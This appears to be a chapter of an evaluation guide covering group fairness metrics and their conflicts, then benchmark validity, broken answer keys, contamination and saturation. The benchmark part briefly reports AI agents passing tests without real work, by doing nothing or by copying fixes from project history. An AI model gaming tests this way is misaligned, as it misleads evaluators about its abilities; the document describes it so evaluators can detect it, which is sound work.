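An agent that handles 95% of refund requests correctly could still make most of its mistakes on customers from one ethnic group. Group fairness measures can reveal this pattern. The evaluator picks a rate, such as recall, calculates it for each group, and looks at the gap between groups. Worst-group accuracy uses the same breakdown but reports only the lowest score. Choosing the rate is harder than calculating it, because a system that treats groups equally by one measure usually has to treat them unequally by another.

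### Five measures and the questions they answer

Suppose the rail company's hiring tool recommends some applicants for interview, and a panel of experienced controllers has judged which applicants are qualified. Here a true positive is a qualified applicant the tool recommends.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Formula within each group | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
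| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | Do applicants from each group have the same chance of a recommendation? |
| Equal opportunity | Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Do qualified applicants have the same chance? |
| Equalized odds | Recall and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | Do qualified applicants have the same chance, and unqualified ones too? |
| Predictive parity | Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Is a recommendation equally trustworthy for each group? |
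| Calibration within groups | Meaning of each score | Share of true cases among people with score *s* = *s* | Does a score of 70% mean a 70% chance in each group? |

Calibration comes in two versions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses the version in the table, in which the score must equal the actual probability. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires only that each score correspond to the same share of true cases in each group, so the score can be a rank from 1 to 10.

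The names can also mislead. If equal opportunity means that people who deserve the good result should have the same chance of getting it, then it requires equal recall when a positive answer is good news and equal false positive rates when it is bad news. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe it as equal false positive rates, which seems to contradict the table, but in their main example a positive answer means jailing someone before trial.

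The main international reference is ISO/IEC TR 24027, which appeared in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023). It has separate headings for equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity, predictive equality (equal false positive rates alone) and "other metrics", but not for predictive parity or calibration. According to Smith's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023), the document also defines 23 types of bias and describes possible treatments. A companion document, CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024), covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression. CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years.

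### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the rail company. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and Group B has 200. The tool has 80% recall and 80% precision in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified but passed over | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and passed over | 400 | 760 |
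| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Share recommended | 50% | 20% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds and demographic parity. Its developers can't fix this while keeping recall and precision at 80%. At those levels, the tool produces 400 true positives and 100 false positives in Group A, and 160 true positives and 40 false positives in Group B. The developers don't control how many applicants in each group are unqualified. They could raise Group B's false positive rate to 20% by recommending 160 of its unqualified applicants, but precision in that group would fall to 50%.

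Chouldechova expresses the constraint as an identity. With *b* for the base rate:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

To see why, take a group of *n* people. The system finds *b* × recall × *n* true cases and raises, on average, (1 − precision) / precision false alarms for each one. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the (1 − *b*) × *n* people who aren't true cases. It comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for Group B.

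When base rates differ between groups, a system with equal precision across groups can't also have both equal recall and equal false positive rates, with two exceptions. The first is a system that never raises a false alarm. It has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so its recall can be equal too, even if it misses many true cases. The second is a system that finds no true cases.

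Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. All three can hold only when the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let *y* be the average score of true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

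*b* = *b* × *y* + (1 − *b*) × *x*

This rearranges to *x* / (1 − *y*) = *b* / (1 − *b*). The left side is the same for both groups, so *b* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges as well as to software. Equal base rates make a fair system possible but don't guarantee one. For example, giving everybody the same score would then be fair, but useless.

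Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They searched for combinations of precision, recall and false positive rate that differ between groups by no more than five percentage points, and found many when base rates differ by less than 20 points. They also often found acceptable selections of people in five real datasets.

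This is encouraging, but the search used the known outcomes to pick the people, so it proves only that a suitable selection exists, not that a model could find it in advance. The 20-point figure also isn't a dependable rule, because for one Ukrainian school examination the search found no suitable selection for male and female students, whose base rates were only 6.4 points apart.

The size of a disparity also depends on whether the evaluator subtracts one group's rate from the other's or divides them. If the hiring tool's precision rose to 95% in both groups, with recall still at 80%, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to about 3, but unqualified applicants in Group A would still be four times as likely to get a recommendation as those in Group B. That ratio depends only on the base rates as long as precision and recall are equal across groups.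 A company that sets a tolerance therefore has to say whether it applies to the difference or the ratio.

### The COMPAS dispute

Few people would be outraged if unqualified applicants in one group got more interviews than those in another, but the same disparity would seem very different if a positive answer sent someone to jail.

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black people were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers found that it was calibrated.

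Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 of the defendants supports both sides' factual claims. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If precision and recall had been equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS also had higher recall for black defendants.

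ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness requires, and no recalculation could have settled that. An evaluator who used only the measures with their own headings in ISO/IEC TR 24027 would have reproduced ProPublica's criticism and missed Northpointe's defence.

### Equal errors, equal selection or one rule for everyone

Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any one measure of fairness, but they explain the appeal of equal error rates. Two people who go on to behave the same way should get comparable treatment, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to worse treatment for people who have done nothing to deserve it. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rates are 20% for Group A and 5% for Group B, as in the table. Then people in Group A who would never have reoffended serve an average of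 1.8 months more than their counterparts in Group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying one threshold of acceptable risk to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, but two people with the same risk will get the same decision.

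Their objection to equalising error rates is easiest to see by treating the table as a description of defendants. Suppose Group A consists of 500 people with an 80% risk of reoffending and 500 with a 20% risk, while Group B consists of 200 people with an 80% risk and 800 with a 5% risk. A threshold of 50% produces exactly the error rates in the table. A judge who wanted to equalise the false positive rates would have two unattractive options:

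- Raise Group B's rate to 20% by detaining about 126 people with a 5% risk, while people in Group A with a 20% risk go free.
- Lower Group A's rate to 5% by releasing 375 people with an 80% risk, of whom about 300 would reoffend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so releasing dangerous people from one community mainly harms that community.

They also reject the idea that a system becomes fair by ignoring group membership. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied the same cutoff to everyone would therefore have detained some women who were less likely to reoffend than men who went free. They don't think calibration is enough either. A bank that scored people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, might have well-calibrated scores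 for every ethnic group and still use them to refuse loans to creditworthy people in poor areas.

Supporters of equal selection doubt the data that the other two positions rely on. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, gives the example of software that learns from past hires how to screen CVs. If employers used to discriminate against a group, few of its members appear among the successful hires, and the software may learn to prefer other applicants. Demographic parity doesn't depend on those records. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to accept equal proportions of each group. She finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

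The weakness of demographic parity is that it ignores qualifications. A company could satisfy it by choosing carefully from Group A's applicants and at random from Group B's. The people hired from Group B would then do worse on average, which could reinforce the prejudice the measure was supposed to counter.

The single-rule argument seems the strongest of the three when the risk estimates are accurate and an error does about the same harm to anyone it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that those conditions don't always hold. Detention may harm some groups more than others, places may be limited, and a decision about one person may affect others.

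### How a use case narrows the choice

These are reasonable starting points for some common uses:

| Use | Compare first | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailing defendants before trial | False positive rate | Someone who would not have reoffended loses their freedom |
| Screening for melanoma | Recall | A patient with a missed cancer goes untreated |
| Telling patients their risk | Calibration within groups | The patient and doctor act on the number itself |
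| Showing job adverts | Selection rate | No reliable record exists of who should have seen the advert |
| Filling a fixed number of interviews | Recall and selection rate | One group can lose every place even if the scores are calibrated |

The first two rows depend on who bears the consequences of each error. The same score can lead to punishment in one programme and help in another, so the measure has to suit the decision the score is used for. Bell and colleagues use the example of a school that predicts which students will fail and offers them tutoring. A false positive costs the school some money, while a false negative leaves a struggling student without help, so recall is the more important rate to compare.

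Every measure except demographic parity also relies on a record of who the true cases were. For a tool like COMPAS, that record comes from the police and courts. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested and convicted at different rates.

Biased records can make an unfair system look perfect. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. A tool that predicts arrests flawlessly would flag only the people arrested, so it would have 100% recall and precision in both groups when measured against arrest records. Yet it would flag 75% of actual reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. No fairness metric calculated from the arrest records could reveal this gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting an outcome that police record more evenly across groups,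 such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences.

Scarcity causes a different problem. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that people in groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that picks the highest scores is likely to leave them out. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified, and the hiring model knows more about the first group:

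| | Higher-scoring applicants | Lower-scoring applicants | Qualified in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 200 with a 60% chance of being qualified | 800 with a 10% chance | 120 + 80 = 200 |
| Second group | 200 with a 40% chance of being qualified | 800 with a 15% chance | 80 + 120 = 200 |

The scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal. But if the company has only 200 interviews and gives them to the highest scorers, the first group gets all of them. The company could reserve some interviews for the second group, but it would then interview fewer qualified people overall. Collecting more informative data about that group would be better. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) finds further conflicts, even among measures that all aim to make scarce resources equally effective for every group.

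Discrimination law can rule out some options, though it rarely names a metric. Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018 that a US employer could be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if the employer meant no harm. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a company's high-school diploma requirement for promotion because it kept out many black employees and had little to do with job performance. The requirement would have been legal if the work had needed a diploma. An American employer therefore has reason to compare selection rates across groups first. If it finds a gap, it needs evidence that its criteria predict how well people do the job.

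The law may also restrict how a gap between groups can be closed. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the most efficient way to reach either demographic parity or equal false positive rates is to set a different decision threshold for each group. American courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race or sex with suspicion, so a public agency that finds a gap can't assume this method is legal.

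According to *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), the EU's AI Act combines traditional non-discrimination law with ideas from machine learning. The Act requires providers to look for bias but doesn't specify a metric, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out. New York City, by contrast, requires a measure of demographic parity for hiring tools.

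An authority may need to know little about an algorithm to find it discriminatory, as two recent European cases about job adverts show. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook's algorithm showed adverts for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time, and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The advertisers hadn't asked for this. Napolitano reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the French equalities regulator found the system discriminatory in February and October 2025 respectively. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that the algorithm aims to reach the people most interested in each advert. Under that defence, a woman's predicted interest serves as the "true" answer, but her interest may reflect the kinds of adverts and jobs women have seen in the past.

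### The draft European standard

The European Commission asked for a standard on bias to support the AI Act's rules on data, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The draft, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano's account of its main requirements is that a company has to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age
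- choose a metric for each risk and justify it
- fix its tolerances before testing
- record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation

The draft acknowledges that a system can't do as well as possible on every metric at once. It also requires the company to show that the system is acceptable.

Fixing the tolerances in advance is probably the most useful of these requirements. In the example with Groups A and B, the gap is zero for recall and precision, 15 points for the false positive rate and 30 points for the selection rate. A company that chose its metric after seeing these results could pick recall or precision and truthfully report no gap.

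A bias profile for the rail company's tool might contain entries like these (the format and numbers are only an illustration):

| Risk | Metric and tolerance | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool passes over qualified women | Recall for women and men, within 5 points | The applicant bears this error, and the company is unlikely to notice it |
| The tool copies past managers' preference for younger people | Share recommended under and over 40, within 10 points | The old hiring records are not a trustworthy guide to who was qualified |
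| Screeners misread the scores of applicants who trained abroad | Share qualified at each score, within 5 points of the score | Screeners treat the score as a probability |

The draft leaves the hardest choices to companies. According to its German catalogue entry, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". A company that sees nothing wrong with a gap might try to argue that it is out of scope, although the requirement to start from the Charter's list should make that harder. Companies also set their own tolerances. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, lists ambiguity about thresholds among the open challenges.

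Napolitano's main criticism is that applicants have no right to see the bias profile, so they can't challenge a poor choice of metric. She also notes that testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes. The rail company must therefore test whether the tool recommends men and women fairly, but it doesn't have to test whether screeners override those recommendations more often for women.

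It is doubtful whether a standards committee should settle such questions. *Standardised bias?*, an opinion piece, describes the dilemma. A committee that decides by itself what counts as fair arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, but if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree, it may wait forever. Requiring companies to choose and explain a metric avoids the dilemma, but lets two companies apply different ideas of fairness to the same kind of product.

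*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* warns that if several vendors each optimise a component of one product for a different metric, the combined system may not meet any coherent standard of fairness. It recommends that vendors disclose their metrics and that auditors test the whole system.

Guidance for particular uses could narrow these differences. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a Dutch guide, free for public bodies, on algorithms that profile citizens. In March 2026 ISO/IEC registered a project, *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations* (2026), which will cover buying, introducing and monitoring AI systems.

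### Small groups, overlapping groups and missing data

A system can look fair to women and to older people while failing older women. Suppose the rail company has 100 qualified applicants in each of four groups:

| Recall | Women | Men | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 40 and over | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

There is no gap between men and women or between the two age groups. The 20-point gaps appear only when the evaluator combines sex and age. Overlapping groups also make the conflict between metrics worse. Bell and colleagues show that base rates differ at least as much between the combined groups as between the broader ones, and usually more.

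But the combined groups soon become tiny. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 400 qualified applicants would average 10 per combination. Even with 20 qualified people in a group, a tool with a true recall of 80% would find 14 or fewer of them about one time in five. A group this small therefore provides only weak evidence of unfairness if the observed recall is 70%, or of fairness if it is 80%. As with worst-group accuracy, the company should pick its groups in advance, and it can enlarge them by pooling several years of applications. It should publish the number of people behind each rate, and say so when a group is too small to judge.

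Companies often don't know which group each person belongs to. Deleting that information from the model's inputs doesn't remove bias the model has learned from other data, and it leaves the evaluator unable to measure the gap between groups. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the bias standard, marks that provision as "not being standardised currently" in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Companies that want to use the provision may therefore get little help from the standard.

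The company could ask applicants to state their group voluntarily, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. It could also guess from names or addresses, which tends to hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants, with recall of 80% in one and 60% in the other. If the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group, the measured figures are:

- 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%
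- 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The true gap of 20 points looks like 12. In this simple case, an evaluator who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6. That doesn't work if the guesses are wrong more often for people the tool treats badly. For instance, guesses based on surnames may miss people who married into another ethnic group, whose applications may also differ in other ways.

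### Why chatbots are a poor fit

All five measures need a positive answer, and most also need a true case. Helping someone rewrite a CV involves neither. A chatbot might write a duller letter for one applicant or suggest less ambitious jobs, and a confusion matrix can't record those differences. The chatbot usually isn't told which group the user belongs to, although a name or a way of writing may provide hints. It can also insult a group the user doesn't belong to, and comparing how it treats different users would miss that harm. Standards offer limited help, since ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers only classification and regression.

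If people use a chatbot for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview someone, the ordinary fairness measures still work. The evaluator should treat the chatbot as a classifier and record its decisions.

For open-ended replies, a practical alternative is to send the same request twice and change only a detail that hints at the user's group. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 requests for career advice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. A grader who can't see the names marks each reply that suggests jobs below the person's qualifications:

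| | Man's version: suitable jobs | Man's version: jobs below qualifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman's version: suitable jobs | 900 | 20 |
| Woman's version: jobs below qualifications | 50 | 30 |

Women got the worse advice 8% of the time and men 5%. Chatbots often answer identical requests differently, so some of the 70 mismatched pairs would have occurred anyway. But if the names made no difference, about 35 mismatches should have gone each way, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

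The result covers only career advice, these names and this definition of harm. The evaluator would need a separate test for other topics, such as medical questions. A good answer about chest pain may depend on the patient's sex, so in that test the grader should judge whether each reply is right for the patient instead of whether the two replies match.

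## Choosing a benchmark and checking what its score means

After choosing a property to measure and a metric, an evaluator needs items to test the system on. Writing good ones is slow and expensive, so most evaluators start by looking for an existing benchmark.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its payroll software. An obvious benchmark to consider is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a real bug report and the code from before anyone fixed the bug, and has to write a fix. It passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. To create the set, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 older problems and removed the faulty ones, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Even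 so, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons that show much of what can go wrong with a benchmark.

### The selection steps

NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks of language models, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It doesn't appear to have published a final version, and the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cites the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft describes benchmarks as most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when the task is subjective or a person takes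 part.

The draft asks evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it matches their goal directly or is only a proxy. The Network has a longer list of checks. The last column shows what the payroll company might write down:

| Check | What to find out | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | What its authors say it measures, and how they built and checked it | Ability to fix real bugs in Python projects |
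| Link to the construct | Whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome | Related, since payroll code is private and has its own conventions |
| Difficulty | Whether the scores of the systems under comparison spread out | Best score of 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier |
| Quality | How many items there are and how varied they are | 500 problems, but from only 12 projects |
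| Contamination | Whether models could have seen the items in training | High risk, since the problems and fixes are public |
| Cost | Labour, computing, and whether others have published results | Low, with published scores for many models |

The second check determines what other evidence the company needs. If the test used the company's own old bug reports, it would be a direct measure, and the company would mainly need to check that the reports cover the usual kinds of bug. With a related measure such as SWE-bench Verified, someone who knows the payroll code has to argue that work on that code takes the same skills. A programming quiz could at best be a predictor, and the company would need data showing that models with higher quiz scores also fix more bugs.

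The Network also recommends reading some of the items and, where possible, comparing scores with a human baseline, since it is hard to know whether 10% is a good score without one. *BetterBench* (2024) is a broader framework for judging benchmarks. Its criteria include whether experts in the field helped design the benchmark and whether the scoring script is available. Both criteria are sensible, but a benchmark can meet them and still have wrong answers in its key.

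### Weak construct validity

People often make claims about a broader ability than the one they tested. NIST gives the example of claiming that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems.

The largest review of this problem for language models is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each one.

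| What the paper or benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are a bit uncertain because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so the 53.4% reflects how well researchers document their work as much as the quality of their benchmarks.

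Bean and colleagues describe two common reasons a score may not accurately measure the construct. First, the items may also require some other skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which some models have difficulty producing. Second, the items may be an unrepresentative sample of the possible ones. The questions in AIME, an American mathematics competition, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy because contestants can't use calculators. A high AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers common in payroll software.

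An evaluator can check how much a required format lowers a model's score by asking the same questions again and accepting answers in any format. If a model gets 70% when the benchmark requires JSON and 84% when it doesn't, the 14-point difference has to do with formatting. That difference may still matter to a company whose other software reads the answers, but it shouldn't count against the model's reasoning.

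It also helps to sort a model's wrong answers by cause. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has been a popular test of reasoning, but its creators acknowledged that the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. If most of a model's errors came from misreading the questions, its score would be a poor measure of its reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths but are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

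Evaluators can also check a benchmark statistically, with a method psychologists have used since the 1950s. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on benchmarks of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 benchmarks. If, across 30 models, a new maths benchmark correlates at 0.6 with other maths benchmarks and at 0.9 with a reading test, it is probably measuring reading more than maths. High correlations among maths benchmarks alone are limited evidence that they measure maths, since newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

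### Wrong answer keys

Even a well-conceived benchmark can mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem asked for a program to read Python's type hints, and its tests would accept only a solution containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentioned.
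- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One set of tests covered three separate bugs, but the agent had a report of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 points for a better model to gain.

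OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation because about 30% of those tasks were broken too. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

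*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Some of the broken tasks must be passable, because no model could have scored 80.3% if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass.

An evaluator therefore has to look for tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient. Reading the items that all the best models fail is an efficient way to find the strict ones. To find the lenient ones, the evaluator also needs to read a sample of the answers that passed. OpenAI's first audit could easily have missed lenient tests, since it covered only problems that o3 often failed. After finding errors, the evaluator should correct or remove the faulty items and recalculate the scores for every model, including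 older ones.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers may contaminate a benchmark by accident, because they train models on huge collections of internet text and code, including the projects that supplied the problems for SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt them. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to elicit details that a model could produce only if it had already seen the problem or its fix. All three models produced such details for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

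This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which suggests that the gain wasn't trivial. One of them required a specific parameter name that the description didn't make clear, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the project's later release notes. Contamination and bad answer keys can therefore reinforce each other, because a model that has seen the fix gains most on problems where the tests require something the description leaves out.

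Evaluators who can't question a model this way can compare its scores on old and new items. Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's public problems and 62% of new ones that the same people wrote in the same way. The new problems might be harder, which the evaluator can check by testing an older model whose training ended before either set came out. If the older model passes 40% of each set, the two are about equally hard, and contamination is the likely reason for the first model's 18-point gap. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's, which probably means that contamination has raised their scores on the original.

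The most reliable remedy is to keep the items private. NIST is doing this in its AI Technology Evaluation, to which outside developers can submit models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because the first of four planned phases has few datasets and tasks. Outsiders can't check the answer key when items are private, but evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing old items when they replace them.

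A weaker remedy is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that AI developers can find the files and leave them out of training. It works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the questions elsewhere without the string. The payroll company can more easily test on its own bug reports, which have never been public.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

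Agent benchmarks usually grade the final state, such as the contents of a booking database, so an agent can sometimes pass by reaching the right state for the wrong reason.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a scoring problem in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used in their reliability study. Some of its simulated airline customers ask for things that the rules forbid, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent with a score of 60% may therefore be much worse than it looks. If it passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes, it succeeds on only 35% of the rest (22 of every 62).

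The easiest way to find out whether a benchmark gives passing grades for doing nothing is to run a do-nothing agent through it before testing any real ones. Zhu and colleagues also offer a checklist that separates two questions: whether only an agent with the ability being tested can solve a task, and whether a passing grade means that the agent really solved it. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, applying the checklist reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%. For τ-bench, a better grading rule might also require the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

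Agents can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history. Removing that history would have prevented this. Internet access creates a similar risk, and Smith reports that NIST's draft treats whether to allow it as an especially important decision. An evaluator who allows it should read some of the agent's logs, because the final score won't show whether the agent looked up the answer.

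### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, developed an index of saturation and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. They take the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best model's score, *s*₅, and compare the gap with the random error expected in it:

error = √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m* )

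ratio = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / error

saturation index = exp(−ratio²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. For *m*, the researchers use the square root of the number of test items rather than the number itself, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have tiny errors and look unsaturated.

That choice makes a big difference to individual results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%. With *m* = 20, the error is 9 percentage points and the index is 0.95, which Akhtar and colleagues call "very high" saturation. With *m* = 400, the error is 2 points and the index is 0.38, or "moderate". When they made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The index is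 therefore better for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks than for deciding whether either is saturated.

The researchers found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and it was more common in older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks were less prone to it, though the researchers caution that differences in age complicate comparisons between kinds of benchmark. Keeping test data private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It also isn't evidence against using private data to prevent contamination, because models can saturate a benchmark without having seen its test data.

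Saturation can be a good sign. If the top models all score 98% on a valid benchmark, the task is more or less solved, and a buyer who needs only that task can choose on price or speed. If the best scores instead cluster at, say, 80%, the remaining items may be broken, as many were in SWE-bench Verified, or current models may share a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues call it "stagnation" when the top models are indistinguishable but haven't reached the benchmark's ceiling. They admit that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation because good estimates of the ceiling are rare. Reading the failed items is the best way to tell them apart.

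A developer tracking progress needs a harder benchmark once the old one is saturated, and should run both on the same models for a while to see how the two sets of scores relate.

### Picking the best of many submissions

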